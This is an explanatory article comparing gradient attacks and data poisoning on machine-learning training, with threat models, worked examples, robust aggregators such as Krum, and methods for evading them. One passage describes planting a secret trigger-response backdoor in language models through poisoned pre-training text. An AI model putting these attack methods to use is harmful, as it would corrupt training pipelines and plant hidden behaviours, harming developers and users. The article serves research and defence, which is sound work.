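# Comparing gradient attacks and data poisoning on equal terms

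## What is an attack on training, and what does a threat model specify?

A machine-learning model acquires its behaviour through training, during which the learner (the person or system running the training) uses data to compute a long series of small numerical adjustments to the model. An attack on training is a deliberate attempt to corrupt the model during this process, rather than through the inputs it receives in use after training is finished.

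An attack on training can take two main routes. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies or alters training examples, and the learner computes adjustments from them as usual. In a gradient attack, the attacker sends false adjustments directly, which is possible when many machines share the work of training. (The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, puts gradient attacks under "model poisoning", a wider heading that also covers suppliers who insert malicious code into a model.) Researchers have generally thought gradient attacks more harmful. Judging whether they are right requires knowing how a training step works and what each attacker may do to it.

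### One step of training, and where an attacker enters it

A model has $d$ adjustable numbers, its parameters, which we can write as one vector $\theta$. At step $t$ the learner draws a batch of $b$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$. A loss function $L$ measures how far the model's output $h_\theta(x_i)$ falls from $y_i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is a vector of $d$ slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients over the batch and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

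$$g_t = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_\theta L\big(h_{\theta_t}(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how long each step is. Many practitioners use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each coordinate of the step according to the recent size of its gradients.

A toy model will serve as the example throughout. It has a single parameter $\theta$ and predicts $\theta x$, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$. Every input is $x = 1$, so the gradient is $\theta - y$. Suppose $\theta$ is currently 3 and the batch holds four examples with answers 2.2, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.8. Their gradients are 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, with average 1.0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves $\theta$ from 3.0 to 2.9, towards the value 2.0 that fits these data best.

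Large training jobs divide this work. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual arrangement. A server sends the current parameters to $n$ workers, each worker computes a gradient on its own sample and returns it as a vector $V_i$, and the server combines the vectors with some function $F$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, F(V_1, \dots, V_n).$$

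$F$ is the aggregator, which by default is the average. Federated learning is a version of this where the workers (or "clients") are phones, hospitals or other parties that share only updates, not their data. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, describe two common forms. In one, the server picks some of the clients each round and averages their gradients, weighting each client by its share of the data. In the other, federated averaging, each client first trains on its own data and the server averages the resulting parameters.

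A data poisoner changes some pair $(x_i, y_i)$ before the gradient is computed, so an honest machine computes the correct gradient of a bad example. A gradient attacker acts after this computation and replaces some $V_i$ with any $d$ numbers, whether or not any example could have produced them. The standard model of a gradient attacker is the Byzantine worker, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) writes this worker's message as an asterisk in its algorithm, meaning that the message can be anything.

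An attacker who controls one Byzantine worker and knows what the others have sent can make a plain average equal any vector $U$. Blanchard and colleagues prove this by having the Byzantine worker send $nU$ minus the sum of the honest vectors, where $n$ is the total number of workers. In the toy case, suppose four honest workers hold one example each, and an attacker who wants the average to be −2 controls a fifth worker. That worker sends $5 \times (-2) - 4 = -14$, and $\theta$ moves to 3.2, away from the right answer.

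A poisoner can do the same damage here by supplying an example with the answer 17, since $3 - 17 = -14$. But suppose the learner rejects any answer outside the range 0 to 5. The most negative gradient the poisoner can now produce is $3 - 5 = -2$, so the average becomes 0.4 and $\theta$ still moves in the right direction, though only to 2.96. If the same five examples recur at every step, training settles at 2.6 instead of 2.0. The poisoner is weaker in this case because its answers are restricted to a range, a limit the gradient attacker did not face.

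### Combining gradients without trusting them

When some workers may send corrupted values, the learner can replace the mean with an aggregator that limits the effect of outliers. Yin and colleagues study two such aggregators. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the workers' values in each of the $d$ coordinates separately, so its output may be a vector that no worker sent. The coordinate-wise $\beta$-trimmed mean discards the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

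MultiKrum looks at whole vectors instead. Let $f$ be the number of Byzantine workers the learner wants to withstand. Each vector gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest}(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2 .$$

MultiKrum averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores; with $m = 1$ it is called Krum. Blanchard and colleagues originally picked the $m$ vectors one at a time, rerunning Krum on the remainder, and left open whether one could score the vectors once and keep the best $m$. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved that this simpler rule is robust, using a neighbourhood of slightly different size. Their best guarantee is for $m = n - f$, whereas other authors keep two fewer vectors. Two papers that report results against MultiKrum may therefore have tested slightly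 different defences.

The five gradients in the toy case are −14 from the attacker and 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 from the honest participants. Without the attacker, the mean and the median are both 1.0. With the attacker, the mean falls to −2.0, but the median stays at 1.0 and would do so even if the attacker sent −14 million. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives 0.93. MultiKrum with $f = 1$ scores each gradient using its two nearest neighbours. The two gradients of 1.0 score 0.04 each, 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.08 each, and the attacker's scores 444, so averaging the two (or four) gradients with the lowest scores gives 1.0.

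This example makes the defences look better than they are, because the honest workers nearly agree. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for testing such defences, gives an example where they disagree. Three honest workers send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and a fourth sends their average with the signs reversed. The honest average is (4, 5, 6). The plain mean of all four vectors is (2, 2.5, 3), and the trimmed mean is (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), which is closer but still well short. Some error of this kind is unavoidable. Bareilles and colleagues measure it as the squared distance between the aggregator's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest vectors. They show that for any rule the worst case is at least $f/(n-2f)$, which is a third with one attacker among five workers. Because this bound is relative to the variance,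 an attacker can cause a larger error when the honest workers disagree more.

### What the attacker wants

An availability attack aims to make the whole model useless. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, that means reducing a classifier's accuracy to about 10%, the rate of random guessing. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, used gradient attacks to bring a small network down to that level from about 67%. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe an older example in which an attacker fills messages that will be labelled as spam with words from ordinary correspondence, so that the filter learns to flag legitimate mail as spam.

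An integrity attack leaves the model working but introduces particular errors. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses the narrowest definition of success, which is changing the prediction for one chosen test example to one chosen wrong class while leaving every other prediction intact. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack that makes a speech recogniser misidentify one digit when one particular person says it. In a backdoor attack, the error appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

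A slow-down attack wastes the learner's time and compute. When poison made up a fifth of every batch, one of Bouaziz and colleagues' networks, trained with Adam, needed 34 passes through the data instead of 4 to reach its best accuracy, while that best accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 61.2%. Some attackers want both lower accuracy and longer training, which is the stated goal in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026).

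These labels don't have fixed meanings. Wei and colleagues use "denial of service" for training that never reaches reasonable accuracy, while *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) reserves it for training that fails to converge on the training set, which it treats as a special case of attacks that lower accuracy. A "successful availability attack" may therefore mean a ruined model or a loss of a few points of accuracy, so the size of the drop is worth checking.

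### The other parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, what it may do, when it may act, how much it may do, and what material it may use.

The attacker's knowledge may include the model's weights (its current parameters), its architecture, the training data and the gradients that honest participants send. NIST divides attackers into white-box (full knowledge), black-box (little or none) and gray-box (anything between), but papers use these terms differently. The "white-box" attacker in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, it also knows the parameter values at every iteration. Blanchard and colleagues assume even more knowledge. Their Byzantine workers are omniscient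 and see every honest vector before choosing their own. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker knows less than this. It knows the weights and the aggregator but cannot see the honest batch, and works from an auxiliary dataset, a separate sample from the same distribution.

The attacker might be permitted to add examples, alter existing ones, change labels or send false gradients. *Let the Neurons Die* includes a more unusual attacker that only reorders correctly labelled examples.

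Attacks differ in timing. The attacker fixes a one-shot attack before training starts, but chooses a recomputed attack again at each step in response to the current model.

The budget is usually a contamination rate $\alpha$, the attacker's share of the examples or messages. The same $\alpha$ can mean different budgets, depending on whether it is a share of the dataset or of each batch. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, with a dataset of 50,000 images and batches of 100. An attacker with 1% of the dataset has 500 images, and after shuffling, a given batch may contain none, one or several of them. An attacker with 1% of each batch has one image in every batch. If it may also recompute that image each time, it submits 25,000 different images over 50 passes through the data.

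The feasible set is the set of inputs the learner will accept. In CIFAR-10, an input is an image made of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, with one of ten labels. Clean-label attacks are more restricted because the attacker does not control the label. A gradient attacker may normally send any vector of $d$ real numbers.

Filled in for two contrasting attackers, the entries look like this.

| | User who uploads images once | Compromised worker in federated learning |
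|---|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity: one chosen image gets the wrong class | Availability: accuracy falls to chance |
| Knowledge | Perhaps the architecture; no weights, no honest gradients | Current weights, its own data; in worst-case analyses, all honest gradients |
| Permitted action | Add images to the dataset | Send any update to the server |
| Timing | Once, before training | Every round in which it takes part |
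| Budget | A share of the whole dataset | A share of the messages in each round |
| Feasible set | Valid image files, perhaps with correct labels only | Any vector of $d$ numbers |

Real attackers can be weaker than either column. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers someone who posts web pages hoping they will end up in a language model's training data. This attacker can test its text against publicly released filtering tools, but it has no access to the model or the training pipeline and cannot control which pages the developer keeps. The malicious client in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) fully controls its own local training but has no control over the server's aggregator or the other clients. Its goal is to extract private training records, a third class of objective that NIST lists beside availability and integrity. Goldblum and colleagues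 add that a federated attacker is far from omniscient because it sees only a small slice of the training data.

### Why results under different threat models do not rank the attacks

Suppose one study reports that the compromised worker reduced a model's accuracy to 10%, and another reports that the uploader, this time also trying to lower overall accuracy, reduced a similar model's accuracy by two percentage points. These results don't show that false gradients are more harmful than bad data, because the two attackers still differ in every other row of the table. The worker could see the effect of each message and adjust the next one, while the uploader had to choose its data once, before training began. That difference alone might account for the gap.

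A confound is a difference between two studies, other than the one being tested, that could explain why their results diverge. Bouaziz and colleagues use the word for this mismatch in timing between gradient attacks and data poisoning. Varying only the kind of message and the timing gives four possible experiments, and the two imaginary studies cover two of them, recomputed gradients and one-shot data. Without recomputed data or one-shot gradients, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to each cause. Comparisons within a single tradition can have the same problem. González and colleagues complain that most experiments on robust federated learning use custom code with its own assumptions, threat models and metrics, so that even the defences are hard to compare fairly.

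A ranking would still be valid in one case, where both attackers had the same goal and the one with fewer powers in every other row did more damage. Its method would have to be the better one, because the stronger attacker could have left its extra powers unused. In the imaginary pair, the better-equipped attacker did more damage, and any of its advantages could be the reason.

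## Why did the two research traditions reach different conclusions?

For years, published results suggested that false gradients could make a neural network useless, while poisoned data could only make it somewhat worse. Bouaziz and colleagues describe the field before their work similarly. Outside convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl, only gradient attacks had made a model useless. These results came from researchers in distributed computing, who asked what a faulty machine could do at worst, and researchers in computer security, who asked what an outsider could slip into a training set.

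### Faulty machines and the worst case

The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. Engineers who use this model plan for the worst message a machine could send, because a guarantee that holds for that message also holds for every milder one. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the work on Krum, lists software bugs, network delays, biased local datasets and deliberate attacks among the causes of failure. Its attacker is omniscient and controls workers that can coordinate. This follows the same worst-case reasoning, since a guarantee that relied on the attacker's ignorance would be weaker.

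Lemma 1 of Blanchard and colleagues covers every aggregator that forms a weighted sum of the messages,

$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i V_i ,$$

with no weight $\lambda_i$ equal to zero. Let $U$ be the vector the attacker wants the server to use, and let worker $n$ be the Byzantine one. It sends

$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

and the honest terms cancel:

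$$F=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i+\lambda_n V_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i+U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i=U .$$

Equal weights of $1/n$ give the message used in the toy example earlier. In the general form, adding honest workers doesn't help, because the attacker subtracts whatever they send. Giving a suspect worker a small weight doesn't help either, because the attacker divides by that weight. The server could set the weight to zero, but it would have to know which worker to exclude.

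The lemma concerns a single update, but one update is enough to ruin a model. Under plain SGD, an attacker can set the parameters to exactly $\theta^*$ in the next step by choosing $U=(\theta_t-\theta^*)/\eta$. The honest workers then begin to repair the damage, unless the attacker sends another false message in the next round.

The attack does not depend heavily on omniscience. An attacker that cannot see the honest vectors can subtract an estimate of their sum instead. With equal weights, the average then differs from $U$ by the error in that estimate divided by $n$, which is small if the attacker has representative data of its own. However, the attacker must be able to send an unrestricted message and, to do lasting damage, must take part in every round.

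### Gradient attacks on robust aggregators

Lemma 1 was a reason for learners to stop using the average, so later attacks targeted the rules that replaced it. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) kept the omniscient attacker and specified its limits. The attacker can read the full state of the server and every worker, and all messages between them. It cannot alter the system, impersonate an honest worker or delay a message. It can only submit gradients through the workers it controls, and it chooses them each round after seeing the honest gradients.

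Their attack exploits the large number of parameters. Two honest gradients usually differ a little in each of the $d$ coordinates, so the distance between them grows like $\sqrt d$. An aggregator that compares only distances, such as Krum, may therefore accept a vector that matches the honest mean in every coordinate except one, where it is off by that entire distance. In a network with a million parameters, the error in that coordinate can be about a thousand times the usual difference between honest gradients there.

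El Mhamdi and colleagues report that 18 Byzantine workers among 39 reduced accuracy under Krum by 33% on CIFAR-10. A second rule, which picks the submitted vector with the smallest total distance to the others, produced no useful model. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 27 of 57 workers attacked for only the first 50 of 1,000 rounds, and neither rule recovered. The attacker controlled almost half the workers in both experiments. With 9 of 39 on MNIST, both rules failed at an initial learning rate of 1, while at 0.2 both withstood the attack but learned slowly. Bulyan, the researchers' own defence, runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly and then averages the values nearest the median, and it was immune to this attack.

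*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) replaced the omniscient attacker with one that sees only the data of the workers it controls. If all workers draw their data from the same distribution, the attacker needs to control only a modest number of them to estimate the mean and standard deviation of every value the honest workers will send. It then shifts each value by a small multiple of its standard deviation, so the false message stays within the normal range. The attacker can use the same message against several aggregators without knowing which one the server runs.

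Baruch and colleagues report that corrupting a fifth of the workers reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative drops, since the model scored 59.6% without an attack, so the final accuracies were roughly 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%. The losses are heavy, but all four accuracies are well above the 10% of random guessing, so "destroy" is too strong a word for this part of the gradient evidence. Plain averaging lost the least accuracy because the honest majority diluted the attackers' small shifts. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker could reserve one worker for a cruder attack in case the server uses plain averaging.

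### Poison chosen before training starts

Security researchers assumed a weaker attacker. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) observed that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but may be able to add to it, for instance when a security company collects malware samples from the web. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and training one is a convex problem. The attacker copies a training point, flips its label, and then moves the point step by step in whichever direction most increases the error on a separate validation sample, recomputing the classifier after each move.

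Bad data looked very harmful in example runs on pairs of MNIST digits, where adding a single point made this way to 100 training images raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attacker knew the training data, an assumption Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst case.

Neural networks turned out to be harder to poison, and the form of the attacker's problem suggests why. Write $D$ for the clean training data, $P$ for the poison and $D_{\text{val}}$ for the validation sample. The attacker wants

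$$\max_{P}\; L\big(D_{\text{val}},\,\theta^*(P)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(P)\in\arg\min_{\theta} L(D\cup P,\,\theta).$$

The second expression represents the entire training process. To improve the poison, the attacker has to work out how the end point $\theta^*$ moves when $P$ changes. For a support vector machine, the attacker can derive this from the conditions that define the optimum. A neural network has many possible end points, and training takes thousands of updates to reach any of them. A gradient attacker avoids this problem because it sees the current model and only has to plan the next step.

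In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) made the calculation feasible for networks by running a limited number of training steps and then tracing them backwards. They tested it on spam filters trained on 100 emails. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a network with ten hidden units. They also tested a convolutional network (the usual design for images) with more than 450,000 parameters. Ten poisoned images among about 1,000 had no significant effect on it, although the same number raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. They concluded only that deep networks seemed more resilient to such small amounts of poison.

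Some earlier attacks also succeeded largely because the training sets were small. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) held the poison at 3% and found that two older attacks weakened as the training set grew. On the full MNIST dataset, the back-gradient attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Their own method trains a second network to generate all the poisoned images together, with their correct labels. With poison equal to 3% of the clean training set, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.4% to 65.2% for a small convolutional network and from 95.0% to 89.4% for ResNet-18, a widely used deeper network.

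That attacker knew the training data, the model and the training procedure, so ignorance of the victim doesn't explain the modest losses. A small budget doesn't fully explain them either. Lu and colleagues raised the amount of poison until it equalled the clean data, and accuracy still fell by much less than that amount might suggest. The losses may have been modest partly because the poison was hard to compute. The ResNet-18 attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, and such a hard search may have missed a stronger poison.

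Other work also suggested that poisoning has limited effect. Zhao and Lao (2022) produced their poison with a generative network, and Bouaziz and colleagues list this attack, along with that of Lu and colleagues, among those that only slightly lowered performance. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) judged poisoning to be of limited harm in production federated learning. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) improved on the earlier one-shot attacks, but also derived a threshold for the share of poison below which an attacker cannot bring the model to a given set of target parameters.

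### Precise errors from very little poison

One-shot poison works much better for causing one particular error than for lowering overall accuracy. To lower accuracy, the attacker has to work against almost every clean example in the training set, whereas clean examples only loosely constrain the model's answer to one unusual input.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) introduced gradient matching, a method for making a network misclassify one chosen image. The attacker starts with a network already trained on clean data and computes the gradient that would push it towards the wrong answer. The attacker then makes small changes to correctly labelled training images until training on them produces a gradient in nearly the same direction. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, the attack needed to alter only about 0.1% of the images. The attacker matches gradients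 at one fixed model before the victim's training begins, so the attack depends on the match holding well enough as the victim's parameters change. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet studied this method for lowering overall accuracy with a small amount of added poison.

More recently, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) used one-shot poison on language models during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. The poison taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither sequence appeared in the training text. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) was enough, and the models' benchmark scores did not drop. The paper presents the method as a way for dataset owners to detect that someone has trained on their data. Because the method is meant to leave the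 model undamaged, this tiny budget does not indicate how much poison an availability attack would need.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Knowledge | Permitted action | Timing | Budget | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | Everything, including honest gradients | Send any vector | Every round | One worker | Control of the update | The average equals any chosen vector (proof) |
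| El Mhamdi and colleagues | Everything, including honest gradients | Send any vector | Every round | 18 of 39 workers | Availability | CIFAR-10: 33% fall under Krum; no useful model under a second rule |
| Baruch and colleagues | Current model; data of corrupted workers | Send any vector | Every round | 20% of workers | Availability; backdoors in other tests | CIFAR-10: from 59.6% to about 20% under Krum, 43% under averaging |
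| Biggio and colleagues | Training data, algorithm | Add a mislabelled example | Once | 1 point added to 100 | Availability | Support vector machine: error from 2–5% to 15–20% |
| Muñoz-González and colleagues | Training data, algorithm | Add mislabelled examples | Once | 15% (spam); about 1% (digits) | Availability | Small network: error up to 25%; convolutional network: no significant change |
| Geiping and colleagues | Architecture; clean data to train a stand-in model | Slightly alter correctly labelled images | Once | About 0.1% of ImageNet | Integrity | One chosen image misclassified |
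| Lu and colleagues | Training data, model, training procedure | Add correctly labelled images | Once | 3% of the clean set | Availability | CIFAR-10: losses of 4.3 and 5.5 points |
| Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues | Nothing from the victim's training run | Add text | Once | Under 0.005% of tokens | Integrity | Model learns a secret response |

In the table, every gradient attacker can send any vector and acts in every round, while every data attacker must submit training examples and acts once. The timing confound described earlier therefore affects every comparison between the two groups.

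The attackers' budgets also differ, from nearly half the workers to a few thousandths of a percent of the text, but budget alone probably doesn't explain the gap in accuracy. When Baruch and colleagues corrupted only 5% of the workers, accuracy under Krum still fell by a third, whereas Lu and colleagues could add as many poisoned images as there were clean ones without ruining a network. Krum does make Baruch's result easier to get, because it adopts a single worker's vector and one false message can therefore decide the whole update. Knowledge of the data doesn't explain the gap either, since Baruch's attacker saw a fifth of the data and did more damage than Lu's, which saw the whole training set.

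Baruch's attacker also had another advantage, because it received the current model in every round. Lu's attacker had to produce images that would harm a network trained from a new random start, whose parameters it would never see. The two main candidate explanations for the different conclusions are therefore the gradient attacker's freedom to send any vector and its ability to respond to the model during training.

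### Had poisoned data really never destroyed a network?

Bouaziz and colleagues list the first data poisoning availability attack on neural networks among their contributions. Their abstract makes a narrower claim about reducing a network to random guessing with a minority of poisoned points. The difference matters because attackers who could change the whole training set had already done this kind of damage.

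Researchers call the altered images in such attacks "unlearnable examples". The attacker slightly changes every training image, or nearly every one, and leaves the labels alone. In the two-level problem above, the learner minimises $L(P,\theta)$ instead of $L(D\cup P,\theta)$, so it has no clean data with which to correct the model.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) altered each training image just enough for an already trained network to mistake it for a different class, but kept the original label. A picture labelled "dog" might then contain faint features that networks associate with cats. A new network trained on these images learns to connect such features with the wrong labels, and it makes the same mistake on unaltered test images. This may be why its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below the 10% expected from random guessing. The attack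 was one-shot and used valid images, so neither restriction prevents poisoned data from ruining a network.

Lu and colleagues leave such attacks out of their main comparison because the attacker would first have to break into the learner's database. They think the method is better suited to people who publish images and don't want anyone to train on them, though they note that critics say it gives these people "a false sense of security". They also stress that adding poison to a clean dataset can never make the whole dataset poisoned, and that this seemingly minor difference can greatly change how well an attack performs.

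Among the studies discussed here, the claim to be first therefore holds only for attackers who control a minority of the examples. None of the one-shot attacks in the table reduced a neural network to chance-level accuracy under that limit. Bouaziz and colleagues kept the limit but let the attacker choose new poison at every step.

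## How can one threat model cover both kinds of attack?

To compare false gradients with bad data fairly, an experimenter has to put both into the same training run and let both attackers act equally often. Bouaziz and colleagues do this by describing training generally enough that an example and a gradient are both messages to the learner.

### Messages, aggregator and update

Their framework starts from a set of sources, which they call gradient generation units. Each unit contributes one message per step. A unit might be a single training example, a machine in a distributed system or a user account on a social network. Three functions describe the step. Message produces the batch $S_t$, Agg (the aggregator) combines the gradients into one vector, and Update changes the weights:

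$$S_t = \text{Message}(D_{\text{train}}, t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{Update}(\theta_t, \text{Agg}, S_t).$$

In ordinary centralised training, each message is an example, and the learner computes the gradient itself. In federated learning, each message is a gradient or model update that a worker has already computed. The choice of Message therefore depends on whether the learner relies on its sources to compute gradients, and this choice alone determines whether a malicious unit can carry out data poisoning or a gradient attack. The rest of the step is the same, and the aggregator always works on gradients. A learner that collects examples can therefore still use MultiKrum, provided it keeps each example's gradient separate.

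One iteration, with $n_b$ honest units and $n_p$ malicious ones, runs in this order:

1. The honest units produce their messages. The attacker does not see them.
2. The attacker reads the current weights $\theta_t$, draws a batch from its auxiliary dataset and computes the gradients of those examples. Their average, $g^a$, is its estimate of the honest average.
3. The attacker chooses a harmful target. In the attack known as gradient ascent, the target makes the overall average point directly away from $g^a$, so that SGD climbs the loss instead of descending it.
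4. A gradient attacker sends the target as it is. A data poisoner searches for examples whose gradients come as close to the target as possible, adjusting the pixels little by little and clipping them back into the permitted range each time.
5. The malicious messages join the batch, where they make up a share $\alpha = n_p/(n_b+n_p)$.
6. The learner computes any gradients it has not received, aggregates them and updates the weights. The attacker then starts again from $\theta_{t+1}$.

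The search in step 4 comes from privacy research, where an eavesdropper tries to reconstruct someone's training data from the gradient it produced. The eavesdropper knows a solution exists because a real example produced the gradient. A poisoner can't be sure of this, because it made up its target gradient and an example that produces that gradient may not exist.

The toy model from earlier shows how the two attackers differ. The parameter $\theta$ is 3, and the four honest gradients average 1.0. Suppose the attacker's auxiliary examples have the answers 1.9 and 2.3, so it estimates the honest average as 0.9. With one message in five, it needs a gradient of −8.1 to bring the average of all five to −0.9 by its estimate. When a gradient attacker sends −8.1, the true average becomes −0.82 instead, because the estimate was slightly wrong, and $\theta$ rises to 3.082. A data poisoner would need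 an example with the answer 11.1 to produce that gradient, so under the earlier limit of 5 it can do no better than before, and $\theta$ still falls to 2.96.

### An algorithm for testing defences

Bouaziz and colleagues liken their recomputing attacker to Algorithm 1 in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017). The two are only partly alike, because Algorithm 1 had a different purpose. Steinhardt and colleagues wanted an upper limit on the damage from every possible attack, since testing a filter for bad training data against known attacks shows little about how it would handle attacks that nobody has tried.

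Their attacker adds $\epsilon n$ examples to a clean dataset $D_c$ of $n$ examples. The defender discards whatever lies outside a feasible set $\mathcal F$, for instance points too far from the average of their class, and trains on the rest. With $\ell$ for the loss on one example and $L$ for the total loss over a dataset, the quantity to bound is

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal F}\;\min_{\theta}\; \tfrac1n L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)\;\le\;\min_\theta U(\theta), \qquad U(\theta)=\tfrac1n L(\theta;D_c)+\epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F} \ell(\theta;x,y).$$

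On the left, the attacker chooses a dataset $D_p$ and the learner then fits it. On the right, the learner chooses a model first and the attacker responds. Moving second can't hurt the attacker, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the left. It is also far easier to compute, because the attacker's best response to a fixed model is to repeat the single worst example.

Algorithm 1 simulates this game. In each round it finds the feasible example with the highest loss under the current model, records the value of $U$, and updates the model a step towards fitting both the clean data and that example. After $\epsilon n$ rounds it returns the lowest recorded $U$, which is the ceiling, and the list of worst examples, which is a candidate attack. If the loss is convex, a good online learning method makes the gap between the ceiling and the loss caused by the candidate attack small for large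 datasets.

The damage from poisoning depended heavily on the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues trained support vector machines on data screened by a filter that used the true class averages. On images of the digits 1 and 7, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data ($\epsilon = 0.3$, or 23% of the combined set). On film reviews, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

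The learner in this loop is a simulation inside the attacker's own calculation, and the output is a fixed dataset that the attacker submits once, so this is a one-shot attack by the definitions used here. Bouaziz and colleagues in effect kept the loop but replaced the simulated learner with the real one. They lost the upper bound, which requires the clean data and a convex loss. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that with non-convex losses their method might still produce attacks, but its upper bounds would no longer be valid. Experiments on neural networks in the shared threat model can therefore show that a given attack works, but a failed attack doesn't show that the learner is safe.

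*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an upper limit on the damage from an attacker who watches the training. This attacker sees everything the learner has done so far before choosing the next bad example, as a malicious user might when a company keeps updating a model on user feedback. The paper derives bounds on the damage for mean estimation and linear classification, and leaves deep networks to later work. Its contamination rate is the probability that each arriving example is poisoned, so the attacker's share of the data matches that rate on average but not in every batch.

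### What each tradition gave up

The attacker in the shared threat model knows the weights, the aggregator, the update rule and the form of the messages. It also has an auxiliary dataset that stands in for the honest batch, which in the experiments is a separate part of CIFAR-10. The attacker is guaranteed a share $\alpha$ of every batch, and any data it sends must belong to the feasible set.

| | Usual gradient attacker | Usual data poisoner | Either attacker in the shared model |
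|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every round | Once, before training | Every step |
| Current weights | Known | Unknown | Known |
| Honest participants' data | Often known in full | Often known in full | Unknown; auxiliary dataset instead |
| Budget | Share of the workers | Share of the dataset | Share of each batch |
| Message | Any vector | Valid example | Any vector, or an example from the feasible set |

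Researchers who study gradient attacks had to drop the assumption that the attacker is omniscient. This was a small concession, since Baruch and colleagues had already designed an attack that didn't need it. The researchers also accepted a less realistic weighting of gradients. In the experiments, a false gradient has the same weight as the gradient of one honest example, whereas a worker's gradient in federated learning may represent hundreds of examples.

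The shared threat model changes the usual assumptions about data poisoning much more than those about gradient attacks. A poisoning attacker was plausible largely because it acted only once and without seeing the model. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that their version is "an impractical threat model for now" and name four assumptions for later work to relax: that the auxiliary data match the training data, that the attacker can read the weights, that the feasible set is so permissive, and that the attacker can intervene as often as it likes.

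Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, had already considered and dismissed such an attacker in federated learning. They sorted attacks by whether the attacker poisons data or forges updates, whether it can see the model, and whether it acts once or repeatedly. They judged only two of the eight combinations realistic, namely one-shot data poisoning by an attacker that cannot see the model and repeated forging of updates by one that can. They rejected repeated data poisoning by an attacker that can see the model, arguing that someone who can read the model on a phone has already broken into the phone and would do more harm by forging its updates.

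That is a reasonable argument about what an attacker would bother to do, but an experimenter still needs the unrealistic combination as a control. Testing only the other two combinations would bring back the earlier confound.

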